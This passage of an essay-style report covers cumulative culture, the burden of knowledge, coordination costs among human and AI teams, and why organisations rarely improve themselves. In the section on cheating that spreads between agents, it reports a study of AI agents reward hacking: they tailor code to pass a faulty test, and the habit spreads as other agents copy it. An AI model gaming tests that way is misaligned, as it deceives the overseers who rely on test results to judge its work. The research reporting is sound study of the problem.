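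Vaesen and colleagues also question the assumption that everyone copies the best person, since children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that this matters less than it seems. If people copy the best person only a tenth of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes a tenth as fast, but the population needed to avoid decay stays the same. Henrich and colleagues also cite evidence that people first learn from their parents and later turn to anyone who is clearly better. They leave the archaeology of Tasmania for a separate paper.

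Comparisons between societies haven't settled the matter. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another explanation, such as the risk of food shortages. Only two linked larger populations to more complex tools. Henrich and colleagues object that many of the negative studies counted the people in a society, whereas the model concerns how many people share information, including through trade and visits. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, because nobody can count how many people shared information thousands of years ago.

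Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that small populations lose their most difficult skills, because the only tool both sides agree was lost was probably one of the easier ones to make.

### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can decide who learns from whom. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues used a computer game to test the effect of group size. According to *Bigger groups make better tools* in Science News Explores, they put 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players first saw how to draw a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. Over 15 rounds, they tried to copy or improve these designs and could learn from the rest of their group.

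Larger groups were less likely to let their tools get worse, more likely to improve them, and more likely to keep both designs in use.

| Players in each group | Number of groups | Groups making only arrowheads at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 |
| 16 | 12 | 1 |

In *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. They argued that a group of 16 should keep the net more often simply because it has more members, any one of whom could remember how to make it.

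*Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimates that a single player had an 80% chance of making only arrowheads in the last round. If players acted independently, every member would do so in 64% of pairs (0.8²) and 3% of groups of 16 (0.8¹⁶). The results in the table fit these predictions reasonably well. Individuals in larger groups were somewhat more likely to make nets, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

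The experiment therefore supports a modest version of the group-size effect. A large group can preserve a difficult skill even if its average member is no better at it than a small group's, because only one person needs to retain it. Group size helps in a similar way in Henrich's model.

Kempe and Mesoudi found a similar advantage in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, in which 80 people solved jigsaw puzzles. Derex and Mesoudi count five supportive experiments by four research groups, but also cite exceptions. All of these experiments are much shorter and simpler than learning a trade.

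But sharing everything with everyone can slow a group down. Derex and Mesoudi describe an experiment in which people could either refine a design or combine designs developed separately. Highly connected groups settled on similar solutions and innovated more slowly than less connected ones. When everyone copies the current best design, they abandon others that might have been useful later. In models where designs can be combined, progress is fastest when groups have some contact but remain different from each other.

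### Why culture is slow

Every child starts without the knowledge that earlier generations built up. A physicist's child needs about 20 years to learn the physics its parent already knew when it was born. Similarly, an engineer who retires can't transfer what is in her head to her replacement. Much of each generation's effort therefore goes into learning what the previous one knew.

People also find it hard to pass on tacit skills, which they can't fully put into words. Henrich describes how people in Tierra del Fuego made a bone-tipped arrow in 14 steps, using seven tools and four kinds of wood. A learner can watch an expert straighten a piece of wood without seeing how hard to press or when to stop. Small errors make the arrow fly badly, and the learner may not know which step went wrong.

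People can also copy the wrong person, because they imitate prestigious individuals as well as successful ones. Prestige is a useful clue when skill is hard to see, but it can mislead. If most patients recover from an illness anyway, people can go on copying a respected healer's useless treatment for generations. Even learners who choose a great hunter may copy his lucky charm along with his technique.

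It is unclear whether prestige helps or hurts overall. In *Reply to Martens*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) think it plausible that information about prestige would help large populations accumulate knowledge, but say researchers need more evidence.

Writing and schools have made copying far more reliable. They haven't removed the need for each person to read the books and practise.

### The burden of knowledge

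As knowledge grows, each new researcher may have more to learn before contributing anything. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge (*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, 2008).

A researcher can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by specialising more narrowly, which makes it harder to work alone. Jones's example of specialisation is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, perhaps the only person in the world who knew how.

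Jones looked for both responses in American patents from 1975 to 1999:

| What Jones measured | Change |
|---|---|
| Age at first invention | Rose by 0.66 years per decade |
| Inventors per patent | Rose from 1.73 to 2.33 |
| Chance that a solo inventor's next patent is in a different field | Fell by about 6% per decade |

The evidence on age is the weakest. The patents don't give inventors' ages, so Jones looked them up on a website of public records. He found a unique match for only about a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and they weren't a random sample. He also limited the analysis to people whose first patent in the data came between the ages of 25 and 35. Still, the upward trend appeared in most fields, and *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) found that the average age at notable inventions also rose over the past century.

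Other causes could have contributed, such as cheaper communication, which makes teams easier to run, or employers demanding longer training than the work needs. But Jones also found that teams were larger, and solo inventors were less likely to change fields, in areas where patents built on a longer chain of earlier ones. A burden of knowledge would explain that pattern better than cheaper communication would.

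Inventors' average age at their first patent was about 29 in almost every field, from furniture to nuclear technology. This seems to conflict with the theory, but Jones explains it by people's choice of career. If nuclear technology took ten more years of study for the same pay, fewer people would enter it. Researchers in fields with more to learn therefore study for about as long as everyone else but specialise more, and patents for drugs have twice as many inventors on average as patents for amusement devices.

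The direct loss of time looks gradual. If the age at first invention rose by 0.66 years a decade for a century, someone who would have started at 29 and retired at 65 would lose about 18% of her inventing career. Narrower expertise is a further loss. Both losses lower k for human research, because with each discovery the next generation has more to learn as well as more to build on.

### One education for many copies

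AI largely avoids the need to educate each individual separately, because a computer can copy a trained model exactly. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama takes up about 140 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about two minutes. The copy has all the knowledge and skills of the original, including those that nobody could put into words.

A country that wants 10,000 more physicists has to educate 10,000 people. An AI company trains a model once, over several months, and can then run 10,000 copies if it has enough chips. If researchers later find a better way to train a model to debug software, every copy of the new version has the skill from the start.

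The burden of knowledge is much lighter for AI because a trained model can be copied. As human knowledge grows, training may take longer or cost more, but the company trains the model once and spreads the cost over all the copies. One model can also learn from texts on chip design, materials science and programming, which no one person has time to master together. It may still need to divide a large project among several agents, but a lack of knowledge would less often be the reason.

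An AI model pretrained from scratch has to relearn most of what its predecessor knew, much as every child starts from nothing. But this relearning happens once per model instead of once per copy, and the older model can help by writing training material or checking answers.

Training also can't supply knowledge that nobody has recorded. If technicians at a chip factory have learned to recognise a failing machine by its sound, a model trained on the factory's manuals won't know how. It would need recordings or practice, as a person would.

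### What copying leaves out

Copying a model exactly preserves what it learned in training, but not necessarily what it learns while working, when its weights are normally fixed. An agent may spend a day discovering that a program fails whenever two users log in at once. Unless its scaffold saves this lesson, the agent won't know it in the next session, and thousands of other copies may each spend a day finding the same fault.

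Developers can let agents write notes to a shared memory, or use records of their work to train the next model. Notes are quick, but as in human culture, the writer has to recognise what matters and put it into words. Training can pass on more, but it takes longer and can weaken older skills, as happened to the model in the SEAL experiments. Some lessons also shouldn't spread. For example, customers may not want an AI company to teach every copy of a model what one copy discovered in a private database.

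Identical copies of an AI model also have less variety to select from. In Henrich's model, perfect copying prevents both decay and improvement, so improvement requires another source of variation. Different instructions or randomness in their answers can make AI copies differ, but they still share the same gaps in knowledge and many of the same habits.

Shared weaknesses matter a lot when copies check each other's work. Suppose each of five reviewers misses 20% of the errors in a program. All five will overlook only about one error in 3,000 if they miss errors independently, but one in five if they are copies that always miss the same ones. Real copies are somewhere between these extremes.

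Developers can restore some variety by using several different models or by keeping agents that follow less promising approaches, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive did. But variety takes computing power, and a company under pressure may prefer to run many copies of its best model.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can pick up behaviour from each other even when their weights never change. Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means gaming an evaluator.

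Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. Agents that cheated tailored their code to pass the faulty test. Agents in teams could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted, which showed whether the system had accepted it.

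When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the agents had picked up the method without copying the code itself.

Labeling a cheat as accepted worked much like a sign of success in human culture. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. After an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. An example can apparently teach a method as well as show the group's approval.

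Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. This time the record had no labels. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

The habit didn't always last. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents without that experience. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated in 39% of cases, close to the comparison group's rate. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Written notes passed on little of the cheating, which is good, but useful habits might be lost in the same way.

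These results probably don't apply equally to every model. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

The experiments show copying and selection among agents, but not cumulative culture, because no agent built on a teammate's cheat to make something more capable. Selection also favoured the wrong behaviour, because the most successful example in the record was a cheat.

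Evidence from less controlled settings is harder to interpret. In early 2026, hundreds of thousands of AI agents joined Moltbook, a social network made for them. According to *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), some researchers have found token economies, religion-like movements and manifestos there, while others doubt that anything is really happening.

### Are intelligence explosions social?

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that earlier "intelligence explosions" came from new ways of combining minds, and that the usual picture of one machine improving itself is almost certainly wrong. Language let people build on knowledge they hadn't discovered themselves. Writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members fully understood. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without knowing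 what they did for the whole economy.

They expect AI to continue this pattern. An agent with a hard problem can start several copies of itself, give each a different part of the work and combine the results, and each copy can do the same with its own part. They also report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate between different points of view while solving a problem, and that strengthening this debate makes the models' answers more accurate. They conclude that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents.

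The historical argument tells us little about minds that engineers can change, because people couldn't redesign their brains and had to become more capable mainly through cooperation and better tools. Human progress also wasn't entirely social, since our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size. The debates inside reasoning models could support either view, because they resemble a social process but take place within a single model and come from training that changed its weights.

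The social route and the single-machine route are also compatible. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists groups of agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence, alongside scaling, new paradigms and recursive improvement. A better model could make every member of such a group more capable, and the group could then help train the next model.

In *La explosión de inteligencia que se va a calcificar*, an essay in Spanish, Lerer expects institutions made of AI agents to repeat the dysfunctions of human ones and become rigid. Vaid's teams are a small example of how a bad practice can become hard to remove. When an honest agent posted a warning about an unlabeled cheat, 20% of the agents who saw the warning still cheated. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after the same warning.

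## What it costs to coordinate many minds

A laboratory that doubles its staff rarely doubles its discoveries. The new people have to learn what everyone else is doing, some of them repeat work a colleague has already finished, and others can't start until someone completes an earlier step. If research output rose in proportion to staff, an institution that could turn discoveries into money could hire more researchers, make more discoveries and get further ahead of other institutions. The difficulty of coordinating people is one reason this doesn't happen.

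### Talking, duplicating and waiting

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so a group ten times as large has 110 times as many pairs. If every pair needs to talk for 15 minutes a week, each person in a group of 10 spends a little over two hours a week talking. In a group of 100, each person spends almost 25 hours, and in a group of 161, each spends a full 40-hour week.

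People who don't talk risk duplicating each other's work. If ten researchers each pick one of ten equally promising ideas at random, they try only 6.5 different ideas on average. A repeat can confirm the first result, but it adds less than trying a new idea would.

Workers also lose time waiting when steps have to be done in order, and better communication doesn't solve this. Suppose such steps make up a fifth of a job, and the rest divides perfectly among the workers. Ten workers then finish 3.6 times as fast as one, a hundred finish 4.8 times as fast, and no number of workers can finish more than five times as fast.

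Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s, saw all of this in software projects. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he stated what people now call Brooks's law: "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Experienced programmers have to stop and train the newcomers, someone has to divide up the work again, and the team has more people to keep informed.

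Suppose five programmers have 20 person-weeks of work left, which would take them four weeks. Their manager adds five more programmers. Training takes up everyone's first two weeks, and after that coordination takes a fifth of everyone's time, so the team of ten completes eight person-weeks of work each week. They finish after four and a half weeks, half a week later than the original five would have. With 60 person-weeks left, though, the larger team would need nine and a half weeks instead of twelve. Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification, and it applies best when the deadline is close.

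### What a hierarchy saves and loses

Organisations avoid most of the 4,950 conversations possible between pairs in a group of 100 by having people report to a manager. With one director, nine managers and ten workers under each manager, the group needs only 99 links. But when a worker has news for someone in another department, it passes through a manager, the director and a second manager. If each of the three passes on 80% of what matters, only about half of it arrives.

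Managers have to leave things out, because the director couldn't read everything that 90 workers write. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) describes this loss with a theorem called the data processing inequality. A summary can't contain more information about the right answer than the material it summarises, so someone who could read and use all the original material would do at least as well as someone who saw only the summary. This assumes a perfect reader. A good summary can still help a person or an AI model that would miss the important point in a thousand pages.

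Brooks proposed organising programmers like a surgical team, in which one person does the critical work and the others support them. This keeps the design consistent, but everyone may end up waiting for the surgeon. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tests a version built with AI agents, in which a coordinator assigns work to specialists and combines the results. The system matched other multi-agent systems on quality and used a similar amount of text, but took longer.

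### More researchers, less from each

Economists describe the effect of crowding with an exponent, λ (lambda). Multiplying the number of researchers by some factor multiplies their output by that factor to the power λ. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this the "stepping-on-toes effect" and attributes it to duplicated work and coordination. If λ is 1, there is no crowding. If it is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

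| λ | Output with 2 times the researchers | With 10 times | With 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 10× | 100× |
| 0.75 | 1.68× | 5.6× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 1.41× | 3.2× | 10× |
| 0.25 | 1.19× | 1.8× | 3.2× |

In the example of ten ideas, going from 10 researchers to 20 raises the number of different ideas they try from 6.5 to 8.8. Duplication alone limits the gain to 35%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.43.

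Crowding lowers k, the return on reinvestment. If a better algorithm lets a company run twice as many AI researchers and λ is 0.5, research speeds up by only 41%. But λ applies to researchers working at the same time, and one who works twice as fast doesn't duplicate her own work or have new colleagues to consult. Making an AI model faster may therefore help more than running extra copies, at least until the model has to wait for slow experiments.

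The value of λ is hard to measure because fields often gain researchers while they run out of easy problems. Studies of scientific papers give only indirect evidence. In 2007, Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi analysed about 20 million papers and found that papers by teams were cited more than papers by individuals. Over the 45 years they studied, the average science or engineering paper went from 1.9 authors to 3.5. This shows that teams can do things individuals can't, but a five-author paper would need about five times the impact to match five solo papers.

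Large teams also seem to do different work from small ones. In 2019, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans compared more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Small teams were more likely to produce work that displaced what came before, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. Part of the difference may come from the kinds of problem that attract large teams.

Crowding can also affect whole fields. Johan Chu and Evans reported in 2021 that when a field publishes more papers each year, citations concentrate on papers that are already famous, and new ones are less likely to become widely cited. They suggest that overloaded readers fall back on work that everyone knows. Citations are a poor measure of progress, but the finding is consistent with the fact that researchers don't get more time to read when their field publishes more papers.

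### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999, Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people. They discussed the position in an online forum, heard suggestions from four young chess masters and chose each move by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, takes the game as evidence that human brains work together very inefficiently. It attributes this to the slowness of speech, which carries far less information between people than moves around inside a single brain.

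The game shows that thousands of extra people can fail to make up for a difference in skill, but not that slow communication was the reason. Most of the voters were far weaker than Kasparov, and a beginner's vote counted as much as a master's. Kasparov also read the World's forum, so he could see what his opponents were planning. And the World played far better than its average member could have; Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game.

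For AI, a closer comparison would be one Kasparov against a thousand copies of him. Every copy would be a strong player, and they could divide up the possible moves and examine them in parallel, but they would also tend to overlook the same moves.

### Which costs fall for AI agents

AI should make some kinds of coordination much easier. A new agent can read a project's files in minutes, so the training period behind Brooks's law almost disappears. Agents can exchange text far faster than people can speak. Copies of one model share vocabulary and background knowledge, and they have no competing careers to protect.

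Each agent can still take in only a limited amount of text at once, and models often use long texts poorly. If a hundred agents each write ten pages of notes, every agent has a thousand pages to read. The weights that copies of a model share also contain no information about what each copy is doing right now.

AI agents duplicate work much as people do. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a test in which six agents tried to improve the training of a language model without seeing each other's results. Five of them found the same first improvement, halving the amount of text the model processed between weight updates. The agents used about a third of their budget on duplicate experiments and ran only 50 different ones. The full system, whose agents shared results, ran 71 experiments and trained a better model.

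Shared notes don't always prevent duplication, because they mostly record finished work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) analyses a run in which two agents with shared notes both built the same two features within 13 minutes. With the first feature, neither agent could yet see the other's attempt. With the second, one agent had announced its plan, but the other would have had to reread the right note to find out.

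Scheduling agents' edits in advance works better than warning them about conflicts. In scripted tests for *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), n agents that rewrote the same file at once caused n − 1 conflicts, and automatic warnings came too late to help. A planner that scheduled the edits prevented every conflict, even with 32 agents. But the agents then have to take turns, and waiting uses up some of the time they save by avoiding conflicts.

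### One agent against several on the same budget

Five agents use more computing power than one, so a team may do better simply because it does more work. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives an example from an earlier study of debates between five AI agents. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and debate raised this to 71.5%. But a majority vote among the five agents' first answers, without any debate, was right 74.7% of the time, so the gain came from having more answers, and the debate reduced it.

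The same paper reanalyses nine studies. It covers 474 comparisons between a team of models and a single model that either gave several answers or had a matched budget. The teams did no better than the single model in 74% of the comparisons, and scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. The nine studies aren't a fair sample of all research, since six of them were designed as sceptical tests of multi-agent systems.

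Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams of agents the same amount of reasoning text on questions that require linking several facts. With 500 tokens for reasoning, a single agent averaged 39.0% and a debate 38.0%. Teams did better with 100 tokens, but neither they nor single agents could reason usefully with so few. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost*, likewise found no significant difference between one agent and a team of a planner, an executor and a critic on household tasks in a simulated world. They tested only one small model.

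*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest controlled comparison of single agents and teams. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with the same total budget for a single agent as for a team. In the four kinds of team it tested, the agents worked separately, reported to a coordinator, discussed the task with each other, or both reported to a coordinator and discussed the task. The table shows how much better or worse the best and worst kinds of team did, relative to a single agent's score.

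| Task | One agent's score | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Across all tasks and team types, the average effect was close to zero (−0.3%). Picking the best of four team types after seeing the results also makes teams look a little better than they are.

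The financial tasks divide naturally, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third studies the company's operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could build a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting job was necessary. The agents' messages to each other used up the budget the agents needed for thinking.

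Kim and colleagues also found that teams usually stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. If that holds, better models will gradually remove the benefit of teams on any particular task, though people will also give those models harder tasks. The threshold is only a rough guide, because the data come from six sets of tasks and the direct test of the pattern is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for this.

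### When agents work on the same code

Software development is an important case, because self-improving AI systems consist largely of software. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same program. The agents could send each other messages but couldn't see each other's work. When the agents ran on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both features worked in about 25% of cases, roughly half the success rate of one agent that built both.

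The agents used up to 20% of their steps to communicate, which reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use, so the combined program failed. In a review of 50 failures, the most common cause, at 42%, was that an agent ignored what its partner had clearly said it was doing.

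In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that decline is unavoidable if every extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If each feature worked as often as the two-agent result implies, three features would all work 57% of the time and four 47%. The rest of the decline suggests that coordination got harder.

Better tools can change the result. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system that catches conflicting edits as soon as an agent tries to save them. When the maximum team size rose from two agents to eight, the team completed 10 of 16 software projects instead of 7. The work took about 13 hours either way, but the total cost rose from $199 to $429, or about 50% more per completed project.

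This system used both a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and better tools, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. The results from CooperBench and from Kim and colleagues come from models that developers have since replaced, so they are better evidence of where coordination fails than of how often it fails today.

### Where extra agents help

Extra agents help most when they can work for a long time without needing anything from each other. Physical experiments are a good example, because much of the work is waiting. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent tests its own ideas on its own robot and can copy successful methods from the others. Adding agent-robot pairs greatly shortened the time needed to find a reliable way to control the robots.

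The evidence on open-ended research is mixed. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that four agents working in parallel beat one on three of four discovery tasks, including by 21% on a programming-contest problem. They did no better than one agent on the fourth, an AI research problem and the task closest to recursive self-improvement. This is only one task, but it shows that parallel work doesn't always help research.

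Agents can also gain from talking if each has information the others lack, but they may not share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of a small model different parts of the evidence for a decision. After debating, they chose correctly 18% of the time, compared with 93% for a single copy that had all the evidence. In 94% of the problems, at least one copy left out evidence that only it had. Psychologists have found a similar weakness in human groups, which tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

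The best number of agents varies. In a side experiment by Kim and colleagues that tested teams of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro without a coordinator peaked at a smaller size. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a project in which a managing agent divided work less carefully among eight agents than among smaller teams, so more agents changed the same part of the program. Larger teams may therefore need better managers.

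### Checking each other's work

A team can catch mistakes that a single agent would miss. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while teams whose members worked separately made 4.6% more.

But different models can share blind spots too, not only copies of one model. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli estimated how many independent judges they were worth:

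effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges (not the return on reinvestment), and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as its best member, while a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

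The equivalent figure for human judges was 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the question set. Human judges may have had an advantage, because Kohli defined the right answer as the one most people chose. If several models shared a reasonable but unpopular reading of an ambiguous sentence, they all counted as wrong.

Discussion can make shared errors more common. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with the small model, five agents agreed on the wrong answer after debating in 16.4% of exam questions. Without debate, five separate answers agreed and were wrong in only 2.4%.

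How much shared errors matter depends on the subject. According to *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all the models tested got the same questions wrong on about 5% of one mathematics benchmark, so no way of choosing among their answers could have scored above about 95%. In a set of graduate-level science questions, every question was answered correctly by at least one model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to make more similar errors. If that continues, a panel of AI reviewers could become less independent as its members improve. Adding reviewers wouldn't fix this, but an outside check, such as running the code under review, might.

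## Why organisations seldom get better at improving themselves

A company can change much more about itself than a person can. Within a few months, its directors can split a department in two, replace half the managers and write new rules for hiring. If fixed brains were the only obstacle, some organisation should by now have found a better way to improve itself, used it to find a still better one, and far outperformed its rivals. Coordination problems are part of the reason this hasn't happened, but they mainly limit how much an organisation gains from growing. They don't explain why firms so often fail to keep better practices or build on them.

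### Why competition doesn't evolve better firms

Evolution improves organisms without anyone planning it, and it is tempting to think that competition does the same for companies. Yudkowsky examines this idea in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), using the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

change in the average of a trait = covariance of the trait with relative fitness

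Relative fitness is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together. Suppose 50 of 100 weaving firms inspect their cloth every day. Over one generation, each firm that inspects daily produces 1.2 new firms on average, and each of the others produces 0.8. If every new firm works exactly as its parent did, 60 of the next 100 will inspect daily. The covariance between daily inspection and relative fitness is 0.1, which equals the rise in the share of firms that inspect daily, from 0.5 to 0.6.

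Real firms copy themselves imperfectly, because much of a company's character comes from a few senior people, who can't run both the parent and every spin-off. Suppose selection adds 10 points to the average quality of firms in each generation, but new firms inherit only half of the accumulated gain. Successive generations of new firms start with gains of 5, 7.5 and 8.75 points, and the inherited gain never passes 10. With perfect inheritance, it would reach 1,000 points after a hundred generations.

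Cells copy DNA with only about one error per 100 million letters, so a gene that gives a 3% advantage lasts long enough to spread through a population, and other genes can then build on it. Yudkowsky estimates that this spread takes 768 generations. If firms produced a new generation every 20 years, the same process would take them more than 15,000 years.

Bankruptcy removes bad firms, so the survivors tend to be better than average, but each round of removal adds little. If half of all firms fail, that settles one yes-or-no choice about how to run a firm. Ten such rounds could at best pick out one design in 1,024, while a design with a hundred yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰ versions. Yudkowsky concludes that people must have thought up nearly everything complicated about a company, and that selection only discards some of the results.

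His argument is convincing but incomplete, because it treats the firm as the thing that reproduces, and practices can also spread between existing firms. In 1982, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed that routines play roughly the role in firms that genes play in organisms, and a firm can quickly copy a rival's routine. How much this helps depends on how easily firms notice good routines and how long they keep them.

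### An experiment in Indian weaving mills

Economists tested this between 2008 and 2011 on 17 family-owned textile firms near Mumbai, with about 270 employees each. The research network J-PAL describes the design in *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*. Consultants spent a month at each firm diagnosing problems and recommending changes. At 11 randomly chosen firms, they then spent four more months helping managers make the changes.

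The consultants focused on 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as scheduled maintenance and sorting defects by type. Before the experiment, 93% of the plants that later got the extra help recorded defects, but only 29% looked at the records daily, and none had a standard system for acting on them.

Within a year, productivity in the plants with the extra help rose by 16.6% and defects fell by about half. The researchers estimated that each plant's annual profit rose by about $325,000, roughly doubling it.

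The owners seem to have passed up so much profit mostly because they lacked information. According to J-PAL, they often hadn't heard of the rarer practices, and they didn't believe the common ones they knew about would be profitable. Competition hadn't driven badly managed firms out of business either, apparently because limits on managers' time kept better firms from expanding. In the terms of the Price equation, growth hardly varied with the quality of management, so selection could do little to spread good management.

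Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the firms in 2017 for *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2018). The table shows what share of the 38 practices the firms used, on average.

| Plants in the experiment | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and four months of help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Diagnosis only | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The plants with the extra help had lost 40% of their gain and the others about two-thirds of theirs. This was better than the researchers and consultants had predicted before they went back, but much worse than the "Toyota way" would suggest. In that view of management, systems for measuring and fixing problems start a continuous cycle of improvement. Every plant that got the extra help improved up to 2011 and declined afterwards.

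Well over half of the practices these plants dropped were lost because a new plant manager took over. Others lapsed when the directors became busy elsewhere. Managers were especially likely to drop practices that needed their daily attention, such as meetings about defects, but nobody who adopted preventive maintenance gave it up. One firm was closing because its owner had died with no close male relative to take over, his widow had decided to sell, and the land was worth more as housing.

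Management practices spread well within firms but rarely between them. Owners copied the practices to their other plants, which had received no consulting, and by 2017 these plants used 47% of them, about the same share as the plants where the consultants had worked. Bloom and colleagues found no firm in the comparison group that reported learning anything from a firm that got the extra help.

There are some signs that improvement led to further improvement. The firms with the extra help later chose to hire more consultants and adopted better marketing, which had not been part of the experiment. By 2017, they ran about 51% more looms per employee than they would have without the help. The estimated effect had been smaller in 2011, but with only 17 firms the researchers couldn't rule out that the effect had stayed the same. The first gain was large and partly lasted, but it didn't produce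 a second gain of similar size, which is what one would expect if the return on reinvestment, k, was well below 1.

### Why stable organisations outlive changeable ones

The mills lost practices through turnover and neglect. Other organisations resist adopting new practices, and this resistance may help them survive.

In a 1984 paper, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that customers, investors and courts prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. To do that, an organisation needs roles and routines that stay much the same from day to day, and these are hard to change. Selection for reliability therefore also favours inertia. Hannan describes this as a theorem that he and Freeman derived from an evolutionary argument.

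Reorganising is also risky in itself. The old routines stop working before people have learned the new ones, so for a while an established firm has some of the weaknesses of a start-up. In 1993, Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett found that major changes at Finnish newspapers raised the risk of failure at first, and that the added risk then faded. A firm that reorganised every year would therefore spend much of its time at higher risk.

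*The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll, 2004) later showed in a formal model that selection favours inertia more strongly when more parts of an organisation depend on each other and its members can see less of those connections. In such organisations, a change in one department sets off unplanned changes in others.

These are theorems about models, and some firms do remake themselves successfully. But the theorems may help explain why few organisations constantly remake themselves. A company can't test a reorganisation on a copy of itself, and it can't go back to last year's version if the people who made that version work have left.

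### How success discourages experiments

Organisations can also get stuck in their existing practices because they learn from experience. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploitation (refining and using what an organisation already does) from exploration (searching for something new). An organisation needs both, but exploitation tends to produce results sooner and more reliably, so people who respond sensibly to results gradually do more of it.

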